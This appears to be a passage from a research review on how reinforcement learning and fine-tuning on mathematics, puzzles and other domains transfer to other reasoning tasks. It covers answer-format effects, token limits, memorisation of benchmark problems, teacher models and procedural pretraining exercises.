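Stojanovski and colleagues looked more closely at algorithms using Reasoning Gym's problem generators. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of task each, then tested them on other categories, with three runs per comparison. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Tested on | Before | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
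|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | 20.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
| ARC-style grids | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |

Algebra training raised scores on arithmetic by 16.6 points and on algorithmic tasks by 7.2 points. Scores on games barely changed, and scores on ARC-style puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids, fell by 2.3 points. The gain on algorithmic tasks is some of the most direct evidence that practice at mathematics can help a model carry out procedures it didn't train on. But algorithmic training raised algebra scores by 29.1 points, about four times as much as algebra training raised algorithmic scores.

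The most puzzling result is that training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8 points. The games model stopped improving at games early in training, so better play is unlikely to explain the gain. The model may have learned something simpler, such as how to lay out an answer, which the training rewarded separately.

Even within a category, the gains on tasks left out of training were often small. Algorithmic training raised accuracy on held-out algorithmic tasks from 52.3% to 59.7%, and games training raised accuracy on held-out games from 0% to 3.3%. The games gain amounts to about five correct answers over three runs on 50 problems, though Stojanovski and colleagues suggest it shows that training can create entirely new reasoning abilities.

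### What happens to logic grids

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, report that mathematics training raised a model's average score on puzzles from 9.1% to 24.1%. They trained both Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-trained version on 10,000 competition problems, and ran similar experiments with code and with knights-and-knaves puzzles. The average combines two tests, and it looks less impressive when they are considered separately.

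| Model and further training | MATH (500 problems) | Knights and knaves | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.4 | 17.9 | 0.3 |
| Base, mathematics | 76.0 | 26.7 | 21.5 |
| Base, code | 50.8 | 13.9 | 31.2 |
| Base, knights and knaves | 68.4 | 94.3 | 30.7 |
| Instruct model | 69.0 | 10.1 | 31.5 |
| Instruct, mathematics | 72.6 | 25.0 | 29.7 |
| Instruct, code | 72.0 | 17.6 | 32.1 |
| Instruct, knights and knaves | 73.2 | 99.1 | 17.9 |

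Most of the base model's gain came from the ZebraLogic grid puzzles. But code training raised its ZebraLogic score even more, and the instruct model scored 31.5% on these puzzles without any of this training and didn't improve with mathematics training. The base model apparently could not give its answers in an acceptable form, and almost any training fixed that.

The knights-and-knaves scores are better evidence of transfer. Mathematics training raised them by 14.9 points for the instruct model and by 8.9 for the base model, close to the 9.0 in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. Part of the instruct model's gain could be recovery, because that model started below the base model.

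Training the instruct model on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised its score on MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, slightly more than training it on mathematics did, though the difference was only three problems out of 500. The same training nearly halved its score on ZebraLogic, which tests a different kind of logic puzzle. It is therefore risky to treat "logic" as a single skill.

The same problem with answer formats affects a more dramatic result in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which tested the SimpleRL models and Open-Reasoner-Zero, another family trained with RL on mathematics. These models scored between 0.5% and 1.2% on newly generated zebra puzzles, at both 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The paper's own Guru models, whose training included such puzzles, scored 39.4% and 45.2%.

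Replies earned partial credit in proportion to how much of the output was correct. In a grid with ten positions, even random entries would be right about a tenth of the time. A score near 1% therefore suggests that most replies contained no grid the marking program could read. These scores can't show whether the mathematics models are also bad at the deduction.

On another symbolic test, the smaller Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics specialist, did better than the Guru model of the same size at working out what input would make a short program produce a given output (69.4% against 61.7%). It did worse at predicting outputs from inputs (65.9% against 71.3%).

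### Six domains and harder problems

In a controlled comparison, Cheng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B separately on 3,000 problems from each of six domains (mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables). In the simulation tasks, the model predicts a program's output or works out what input it must have received. Performance on mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains, whereas logic, simulation and tables improved mainly after training on the same domain. The larger model showed much the same pattern, with some extra transfer to tables.

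How much test scores improved after training on other domains depended on the test's difficulty as well as its subject. Scores on MATH and easy programming tests improved readily, while scores on AIME, LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI improved little or not at all. AIME and MATH both test mathematics, so the claim that mathematics gains from almost any training applies mainly to easier problems.

Harder training problems don't necessarily help with other subjects either. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model on mathematics filtered for difficulty, its best AIME score was 21.7%, compared with 15.8% after training on unfiltered mathematics. Its score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems, was 9.2 points lower. It scored 3.0 points lower on one table benchmark and 3.5 points higher on a harder one. A developer who selects problems to maximise contest scores could therefore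 lose some of the transfer to other subjects.

### Less transfer to models that already reason

Many of the large gains so far come from training base models. Hu et al. instead studied RL on models that could already follow instructions. They compared 18 publicly available RL models with their starting models on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy subjects such as medicine and law. On average, scores rose by 2.87 points in the domains each model was trained on and fell by 3.19 in the others.

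The individual results behind those averages vary widely. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own domains, and 12 got worse in other domains. The average change in other domains is negative only because three models lost between 23 and 28 points. Without them, it would be a gain of 1.3 points. The models also differ in their training methods and data, so the audit can't isolate the effect of mathematics.

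Hu et al. used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, on 40,000 problems from a single domain. When that domain was mathematics, the model's scores rose by 3.1 points on mathematics tests and fell by 1.8 points on all other tests combined. Its programming scores improved, but its scores in knowledge-heavy subjects fell. A different reinforcement learning algorithm gave similar results.

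Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics raised its mathematics score by 6.5 points and its score in the other domains by 1.4. The 1.4-point gain is positive transfer and was statistically significant, though Hu et al. count the result as another failure to generalise because the two gains differ by about five points. Transfer therefore seems to be small and to depend on the starting model.

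Hu et al. attribute the pattern to reasoning structure. Mathematics and code both require precise, deterministic steps, so practice at one helps with the other, while a legal question may depend on weighing ambiguous statements. If this explanation is right, mathematics should also help considerably with logic puzzles, which require precise steps too. None of the 16 benchmarks tests this, and the knights-and-knaves results suggest that the help is modest.

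### Why mathematics gains from almost anything

Training on other material has repeatedly produced large gains in mathematics. In the experiments by Hu et al., training on knowledge-heavy questions improved scores on mathematics tests but not on knowledge-heavy ones. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that RL on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as RL on mathematics with checked answers. Chat prompts have little in common with algebra, so shared content can't be the main reason for these gains.

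In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) tested this transfer by further training the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on only four kinds of grid puzzle, first on a stronger model's solutions and then with RL. They then gave it 100 olympiad-level problems, with 32 attempts at each, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

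The model solved 16 problems before training on the puzzles, 23 after the worked solutions and 29 after ordinary RL. When the RL reward also favoured unusual correct solutions, it solved 36. Each of these differences is only six or seven problems, so the total gain of 20 is stronger evidence of improvement than any one of them.

To find out what had changed, Maniparambil and colleagues trained a classifier to label short stretches of working as calculation, checking, backtracking and so on. On the olympiad problems, the original model averaged 2.8 such stretches per attempt. After training on the worked puzzle solutions, it averaged 19.6, and the number of checks rose from 0.1 to 4.0. So the model learned from the puzzles to write much longer, more careful working on mathematics, which could account for a good part of the gain.

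Ordinary RL then nearly doubled the amount of calculation and cut tentative hypotheses by 70% and backtracking by 80%, but the model still solved more problems. So backtracking can't be the only thing that carries over from puzzles to mathematics. However, the reward for unusual solutions restored some backtracking and coincided with a further gain.

The starting model had already learned a lot of mathematics in Olmo 3's midtraining, so Maniparambil and colleagues describe the gain as better use of existing knowledge. Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues explain the asymmetry more generally in the same way. They suggest that almost any RL can bring out mathematical knowledge because pre-training includes so much mathematics. Logic puzzles are rare in pre-training, they say, so a model has to learn them from practice.

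### Testing the pre-training explanation

If a base model already has a skill, it should sometimes succeed when given enough attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its Guru version on AIME when each had 64 attempts per problem. On zebra puzzles the base model never caught up, as the explanation predicts. But the 32-billion-parameter Guru model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME too. And a base model that can't produce a readable grid would fail at zebra puzzles however many attempts it had, even if it had the skill to solve them.

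*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a controlled study from Carnegie Mellon University, gives more direct support. It varied how often particular contexts appeared in the pre-training data. RL failed to transfer to contexts that were almost absent from the data, but transferred reliably to those that made up more than about 1% of it. This shows that a little exposure can make a large difference, but not that a lack of exposure makes knights and knaves puzzles hard for Qwen.

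When Stojanovski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems, Qwen gained 9.7 points on MATH and Llama gained 1.1, from similar starting scores of 48.5% and 45.1%. Qwen may have gained more because it had seen more mathematics in pre-training, but the two models differ in many other ways.

The asymmetry also has simpler explanations. The knights-and-knaves problems in training and testing all have the same form, so direct practice is unusually effective and transfer looks small by comparison. MATH covers several branches of mathematics, so training on competition problems gives less of an advantage. The base models also start well below what they can achieve on MATH, so any training that improves how they answer can raise their scores.

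Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of pre-training from other causes. A first test could take the models that Zhao and colleagues pre-trained with and without mathematics, train both on knights and knaves puzzles with RL, and then test them on school mathematics. If pre-training is the explanation, the model pre-trained with mathematics should improve much more. Both models would first need brief fine-tuning on answering questions, so that a difference in format didn't affect the comparison.

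An even more informative experiment would do the reverse. Developers could add many varied logic puzzles to one model's pre-training and an equal amount of ordinary text to another's, then give both the same RL on mathematics. If the explanation is right, the first model's logic score should rise by far more than the 9 points Yang and colleagues saw. If both models' scores rose by about the same amount, the difficulty would lie in the puzzles or in how researchers measure performance on them.

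### Which way the updates point

In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models on 1,000 problems from each of six domains, mostly taken from the Guru data, and compared the gradients that the domains produced during training. A gradient measures how the training loss would change with each parameter, and training moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

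Suppose a batch of mathematics problems has gradient g, and logic problems have gradient h. After a step of size η on the mathematics, the loss on logic is approximately

$$L_{\text{logic}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx L_{\text{logic}}(\theta) - \eta \, (g \cdot h)$$

Practice at mathematics should also help with logic if g · h is positive, and hurt if it is negative. Yang, Liu and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

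The gradients for mathematics and code had negative cosines with those for nearly every other domain, and the most negative cosine was between mathematics and code themselves. Tables had positive cosines with simulation, science and logic. No cosine was much larger than 0.15 in magnitude. At −0.1, two gradients are about 96 degrees apart, so mathematics conflicts only slightly with the other domains and is closer to irrelevant to them.

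The separate training runs showed the same order, but mathematics helped despite its negative cosines. Practice on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, and the same amount of mathematics raised them by 5.0. The formula predicts only the effect of one small step. The cosines also come from models that were practising all six domains, and those models may already have made the easy gains that any domain can provide.

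Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is so saturated with mathematics from pre-training that further practice only sharpens an existing skill. This adds to the earlier explanation, since pre-training would then be the reason both that mathematics is easy to improve and that training on it improves little else. But "saturated" seems too strong. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 52.8% on MATH and 4.3% on AIME, so it still had plenty of mathematics to learn.

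### Mixing domains, and their order

If mathematics alone transfers poorly, the obvious remedy is to train on several domains. Yang, Wang and colleagues tried training on mathematics, science and logic in every order, and on all three mixed together. The table gives the scores for single-domain training and some of the combinations.

| Training | MATH | GPQA | Knights and knaves |
|---|---|---|---|
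| Each domain alone | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Mathematics, then science, then logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

The domain trained last didn't always do best. Training on science, then mathematics, then logic gave the lowest logic score of all. In runs with only two domains, training on mathematics and then science gave 40.8% on GPQA, while the reverse order gave 25.4%, about what guessing would get. The later mathematics training may have erased what the model learned from the science questions, or changed how it answered them.

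Mixing avoided the worst of these losses, and the mixed model scored 95.4% on logic, compared with 88.1% for the model trained on logic alone. But elsewhere the paper reports 97.7% for logic training, so whether mixing improved logic depends on which figure is right. The mixed model also trained on three times as many problems. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that training on a mixture of all six domains matched or beat training on the target domain alone, but they used 18,000 problems for the mixture and only 3,000 for each single domain.

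Adding mathematics to puzzle training can still lower puzzle scores. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B averaged 62.0% on puzzles when trained on puzzles alone, but 49.8% when they added mathematics. The combination raised the mathematics average from 47.5% to 49.7%, but programming fell to 44.9%, from 67.5% before any training. Adding code as well prevented that drop and gave the best overall average, 56.6%, but the puzzle average remained at 49.7%, compared with 55.2% for puzzles and code without mathematics.

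Some developers train models on mathematics first, as a foundation for other reasoning. Yang, Liu and colleagues compared this with choosing domains at random and with a method that favoured domains whose gradients agreed with the others. For the Qwen model, the average score over the six domains was 31.8% with random order, 32.0% with mathematics first and 33.9% with the gradient-based method. The results for Llama were similar, at 29.2%, 29.7% and 31.3%.

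The gradient-based method chose mathematics least often, yet the Qwen model trained with it scored 60.1% on MATH, compared with 59.6% when tasks came in random order. Its zebra-puzzle score was 34.7%, compared with 24.9% for random order. At least for small models, developers can apparently replace some mathematics practice with other tasks and lose little or no mathematical skill.

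## How much of the measured transfer is a new skill?

Most of the measured transfer probably isn't new skill. Models gain points in other subjects by stating answers in a form the marking program accepts, by finishing before they run out of tokens, and by making better use of methods they already had. The best evidence for new skill comes from experiments in which a model learns to combine operations it could already perform separately, but in those experiments the model trained on tasks very similar to the test.

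### Answers the marking program can read

Base models' below-chance GPQA scores, and the jump on ACPBench that inflates the Transferability Index, both suggest unreadable answers. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, show how many points this can be worth. They trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false theorems, which they made by deleting one condition from a true one. For instance, a bounded sequence that always increases must converge. Without "always increases" the claim is false, and 0, 1, 0, 1, … is a counterexample. The model practised first by SFT on 1,000 such problems and then by RL, with a program checking each counterexample. These are its scores, in per cent, on ordinary mathematics tests:

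| Test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 13 | 55 | 65 |
| GSM8K | 83 | 82 | 88 |
| MMLU college mathematics | 34 | 54 | 72 |
| AIME 2024 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

The SFT took less than five minutes, so it can hardly have taught the model enough competition mathematics to account for a 42-point gain. Zouak and colleagues explain that the starting model scored 13% on MATH largely because it didn't follow the answer template. The model may also have run out of tokens, as it did on 62% of the items in a separate test of whether theorems were true. Zouak and colleagues call it a base model, but it is the released Qwen3-4B, which already follows instructions.

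GSM8K is the better measure because the starting model already formatted its answers correctly there. SFT didn't improve that score, and RL added five points. Some of the 17% of problems the model missed at first could still have been formatting failures, so better reasoning probably contributed at most five points. The paper nevertheless cites the 52-point gain on MATH as some of its strongest evidence that practice at counterexamples improves mathematical reasoning in general.

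Scoring every answer twice separates the two effects more directly. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with RL. Their strict score required the right answer in the right format, while their lenient score ignored the format. A short run raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5% and use of the format from 9.2% to 53.3%, but the lenient score changed much less. Another 2,000 steps of training raised the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%. The model therefore learned the format first and later improved at mathematics by a smaller amount.

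They could also produce the early gain without training. They found internal signals that RL had strengthened, most of them related to step breaks, operators and answer markers, and added these signals to the untrained model's activity. The untrained model's strict score rose to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's.

A format learned on mathematics does not automatically spread to other subjects. De la Fuente and Conmy (*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it for things like gift advice and technical instructions. It boxed 10.3% of those answers. When every training response also began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%.

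De la Fuente and Conmy also tried a sentence that had nothing to do with boxes: "This is one question from a larger set of problems." The model still boxed 62.5% of its answers to other prompts, which they can't explain. Other filler sentences gave figures as low as 21.5%. So a stray sentence could make two sets of solutions with the same mathematics affect other tests differently. Studies of transfer rarely control for differences this small.

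### Room to work

Mathematical training also makes models write longer answers on other subjects. LIMO's answers to grid puzzles, for example, became four times as long. Researchers should therefore give the model without this training enough tokens to finish before comparing the two.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, made this comparison for 20 released models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Their developers had trained all of them by RL on competition mathematics, starting from models that already wrote long chains of thought. Physics served as the out-of-domain test. If an unfinished answer counts as wrong, then

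$$\text{score} = \text{share finished} \times \text{share of finished answers that are right}$$

Suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. If training raises the share finished to 90% and changes nothing else, the score rises to 45%, although the model is no better at physics.

With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the changes in score across physics and mathematics. Yang then picked the problems on which the trained models had finished more often and scored higher, and gave the starting models about 64,000 tokens to solve them. On problems picked at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models' score rose from 44% to 80%, passing the trained models' 68%. On those picked at the 8,000-token limit, it rose from 38% to 59%, closing most of the gap with the trained models' 65%.

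Finishing more answers explains only part of the gain. When Yang tested each model at the length limit its developers had used in training, the average physics score rose by 4.6 points. Of these, 1.7 came from finishing more answers, 2.6 from higher accuracy on finished answers, and 0.3 from "reach", which means gains on problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse cases.

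The 2.6 points are real out-of-domain improvement, but they seem to come from steps the starting models could already write. Yang drew 40 problems that the trained model got right more often. In 12 of them, the two models' answers differed only in form or in how they were marked. In the other 28, a language model identified 26 steps that separated right solutions from wrong ones, and found all of them in the starting model's attempts. In 17 cases, the starting model had written the step even in its wrong solutions but failed to carry it through.

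A base model, by contrast, often stops long before it reaches the token limit. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, gave Qwen3-4B-Base and its RL-trained version a limit of 8,192 tokens on AIME problems. The base model used 3,248 on average and scored 10.0%, while the trained model used 6,504 and scored 19.3%. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", so the researchers forced the base model to begin the same way. This raised the base model's score to 13.2%, recovering about 35% of the gain from RL.

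They then let the base model write everything except where the two models' preferred next tokens differed, and used the trained model's token there. These replacements made up only 4% of the text but recovered 90.5% of the gain, and the answers grew to nearly the same length as the trained model's. Using the base model's preferred token at the same places raised the score only to 14.7%, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit. So RL had taught this model something more specific than to write at length, though few of its token choices had to change.

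A gain may even be unrelated to longer working. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by RL on 40 Reasoning Gym tasks. They then cut the model's working short at successive points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. On 18 tasks, the working had almost no effect. On tasks where the working had little effect on the answer and gave a reader little information, training the model to answer at once produced similar or larger gains. A model that writes more tokens after training therefore doesn't necessarily reason more.

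### Problems the model has already seen

Most of the transfer studies use Qwen models, whose pre-training data may have included some of the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each of 500 MATH problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems exactly and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

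One prompt contained only the start of a question: "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question (for how many n is 2²⁴ a perfect nth power?) and correctly answered 7. Llama made up a different question. On LiveMathBench problems from May 2025, after Qwen2.5 was released, neither Qwen2.5-Math-7B nor Llama completed any question exactly. Qwen3 showed signs of memorisation similar to Qwen2.5's.

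This helps explain why Qwen models improved at mathematics after RL even when the rewards were random or wrong, as Rulin Shao et al. (2025) reported. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding answers by coin toss in one run and rewarding a common wrong answer in another. Both runs raised its MATH score noticeably. The same rewards did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse, and similar methods have failed on OLMo models.

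Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, but training on them still strengthens whatever the model was already likely to write, including an answer it has memorised. This happens because the training procedure limits how far a token's probability can move, typically to within 20% of its old value. On average, random rewards push the probability back up if it drifts below that range and back down if it drifts above. A token that starts at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so it gets only the upward pushes.

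Formatting also accounts for some of the measured gain. The chat template, the markers that set up a conversation, lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score before training, and much of the gain from RL only brought the model back to the score it reached without the template.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen, such as sums of fractions, squares and cubes in five or ten steps. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these. The researchers conclude that memorisation was the main reason random rewards had worked on MATH. That is likely, but random rewards could have failed on the new problems for other reasons. The answers had long decimal parts that the model almost never got exactly right, so they gave partial credit for being close.

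Memorised test problems cast more doubt on transfer to mathematics than on transfer from mathematics to other tasks. Yang, Wang and colleagues got a large gain on MATH by training on knights-and-knaves puzzles, but some of it could have come from the model recalling answers. Memorisation could also partly explain why training on Reasoning Gym's generated mathematics raised Qwen's MATH score much more than Llama's. Freshly generated puzzles don't have this problem, so the smaller gains in logic from training on mathematics are more trustworthy.

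### The teacher's influence

When a model learns from another model, what looks like transfer from mathematics may really be an effect of the teacher. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores every token of it. The signal for a token is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

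where both probabilities depend on the question and the text so far. If the teacher would have chosen a token 40% of the time and the student 10%, the signal is about +1.4 and training makes the token more likely.

The teacher's base model mattered more than the subject of the questions. When the teacher and student were built from the same base model, training on mathematics questions brought the student's LiveCodeBench score close to the teacher's, about as close as training on programming questions did. When their base models differed, programming questions worked clearly better. JustRL, a teacher built from the same base model as the student, was good at mathematics but worse than the student at science. Learning from it lowered the student's GPQA score whether the questions were about mathematics or science.

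Training problems the teacher never solved were also as useful as those it always solved, and school problems from GSM8K recovered over 80% of the usual gain. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used one teacher for mathematics questions and another for science and instructions. Giving the mathematics teacher more of the questions made the student worse at mathematics. This change reduced the influence of the other teacher, which shared the student's base model and was itself very good at mathematics.

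These results may not apply to SFT on written solutions, because a teacher that scores every token gives the student far more information than a finished text does. But the choice of teacher also matters in SFT. Ren, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics solutions, and its programming improved far more with solutions from DeepSeek-R1 than with solutions from Qwen3-32B. Neither teacher came from the student's base model, so shared origin can't explain this difference.

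The choice of teacher, the model that writes the training text, can also lower out-of-domain performance. De la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on advice about animal welfare. Its GPQA score held up better when Qwen3.5-4B had rewritten the advice than when GPT-4.1 had. Sonnet 5's rewrites also lowered the score, while Qwen3.6-27B's were about as harmless as the student's own. Some of the damage that earlier studies attributed to mathematics or SFT may have come from imitating unfamiliar writing.

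### Can RL create an ability?

Researchers usually look for new abilities by giving the starting model many attempts. If it solves a problem in a share p of its attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@64 of 73%. Training that raises its success rate to 60% makes it far more useful, but it could already solve the problem occasionally. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore counts an ability as new only if the trained model can solve problems that it could not solve before training, given the same large number of attempts.

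Even this test can mislead. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts. And a model that guessed AIME answers at random from the 1,000 possibilities would have a 23% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 256 attempts.

The case against RL creating new abilities started from a result by Yue et al. (2025). As Yang summarises it, RL models solve more problems than their starting models when each gets one attempt, but fewer when each gets hundreds. Two results from autumn 2026 mostly support this case. Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards, but the model without RL solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and after further attempts and a closer reading, that was still true of only five.

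Yang's definition of reach is strict, though. It excludes problems that the starting model never solved if it also left some attempts unfinished. Given about 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of the excluded problems that the RL models had solved. Counting those problems as new would raise reach above two points for only one of the models checked, ProRL v2, whose training data included science.

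Other experiments do find new abilities, mostly new combinations of existing ones. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports that Yuan et al. (2025) taught models the functions f and g separately, without showing them f(g(x)), and that RL then taught the models to combine the two. If g doubles a number and f reverses its digits, f(g(47)) is 49. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models only on chains of three functions. On unseen chains of two to eight functions, models trained with RL scored 40.3 points higher on average than those trained with SFT alone.

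In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model wrote programs to simulate bouncing objects. Before RL, it almost never produced a working program for certain combinations of features, such as a moving box with gravity. After RL, it succeeded on 60% to 70% of these combinations without having practised them. It still failed on kinds of motion that required a new idea, such as perfectly periodic paths. Park, Kaur and Arora similarly found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) that practice at Countdown carried over to games with more numbers and to expressions of unfamiliar shapes.

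But models don't always learn to combine skills. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), a model that had seen two operations only separately in pre-training got 0% on problems that needed both, and RL didn't help. The order of training stages also seems to matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL after SFT raised pass@1 on GSM8K but lowered pass@32, while RL applied directly to the pre-trained model raised both.

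### How often a model must succeed first

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. The researchers trained small models from scratch on a text game in which a key usually opens a chest. If the key keeps failing, the player should switch to another tool, such as a hammer. The researchers wrote all the training games, which let them control how often a model would try the switch before RL began.

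RL compares attempts in groups, so it can teach the switch only when at least one attempt in a group switches and wins. The expected number of such groups predicted which runs would succeed. A run had a 10% chance of learning the switch with about 10 expected groups, a 50% chance with 35 and a 90% chance with 80. When the switch made up at most 1 in 232 of the relevant decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it. With four to eight times as much RL, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned the switch.

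A skill that seems absent in one experiment can be learnable in a longer one. The game had nine test rules, and in 191 of 210 runs the model learned to switch tools for either all of them or none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for a particular rule during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The model had transferred a general rule to a case it hadn't practised, though within a single game.

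Qu found the same limit with combinations of simple operations. Models that performed every operation reliably could still fail to improve under RL if they never produced a complete solution. After a modest amount of direct training on combinations, enough for the models to succeed occasionally, RL produced large gains.

This may explain why mathematics gives only modest help with unfamiliar algorithms. RL on mathematics can reward a habit such as checking each step, which sometimes leads to right answers there, but not an operation that never comes up. Training on other tasks doesn't necessarily help with mathematics either. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that RL on search tasks let agents solve some search tasks that they had failed in all 64 earlier attempts. On a set of MATH problems, the agents solved 84 both before and after the training, gaining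 three and losing three.

### An experiment to separate elicitation from learning

None of these experiments trains a model on mathematics and then gives both the trained model and its starting model many attempts at plain symbolic tasks. Such an experiment could start with Olmo 3, whose training data is public, and use chains of an invented operation, ⊕. This operation takes the difference between the digits in each column, then reverses the order of the resulting digits. For example, 347 ⊕ 285 is 241, so (347 ⊕ 285) ⊕ 118 is 731. With ten-digit numbers, a correct guess would be very unlikely.

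Qu proposes measuring two things before training: whether the model can do each step by itself, and whether it ever produces a whole solution. Here the steps are subtracting digits, reversing a number and using one result in the next calculation. With lenient marking and plenty of tokens, the results would point to different explanations:

| Single steps before | Whole problems before | Whole problems after mathematics | Likeliest explanation |
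|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Occasional success | Frequent success | Elicitation |
| Reliable | No success | Success | The model learned to combine steps |
| Unreliable | No success | Success | The model learned a missing step |
| Reliable | No success | No success | No useful transfer |

The researchers would train four copies of a model. The first would get RL on mathematics, and the second would get RL on the same problems with random rewards. The third would use easy questions from other subjects to practise only stating answers clearly and finishing them. The fourth would get as much RL on programming as the first got on mathematics. If the third copy matched the first, the gain would have come from presentation, and if the fourth matched the first, mathematics would have had no special role.

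If a model failed all 1,000 attempts at each of 200 problems before training, that would put its average success rate below about 1 in 67,000. If it then solved a good share of the problems on its first attempt after training only on mathematics, it would have gained a skill that it almost never showed before.

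## Can abstract symbolic exercises teach skills that carry over?

Abstract symbolic exercises can teach skills that carry over, mostly to tasks that need the same operations. In small models, brief training on them also speeds up later learning of language, code and mathematics. Experiments on larger models have confirmed a benefit for language tasks but haven't tested long sums, counting or unfamiliar algorithms.

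The exercises consist of procedural data, meaningless sequences that a simple program generates. One exercise simulates a stack, or pile, of symbols. Suppose the model receives

k v z P t P P w |

Each letter except P puts that symbol on top of the pile (a push), and P takes the top symbol off (a pop). The three pops remove z, then t, then v, which leaves k at the bottom and w on top. After the divider, the model must predict the remaining symbols from the top down, so the answer is "w k". Only the answer counts towards the training objective. The symbols are arbitrary and every sequence is random, so the model has to keep track of the pile.

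### A warm-up before the main training

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave models exercises of this kind before any other training. Besides the stack, the exercises included copying a list, removing its duplicates, merging two lists and closing brackets in the right order. They then trained the models on ordinary data and compared them with models that had started from random parameters.

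With models of about 124 million parameters, a warm-up of 2.1 million procedural tokens was enough for a clear improvement. That was equal to 0.3% of the web text, 0.2% of the code or 0.1% of the informal mathematics that followed. After a warm-up, the models could also reach the same loss (average error in predicting the next token) with 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. The reduction for mathematics required a warm-up of 10.4 million tokens.

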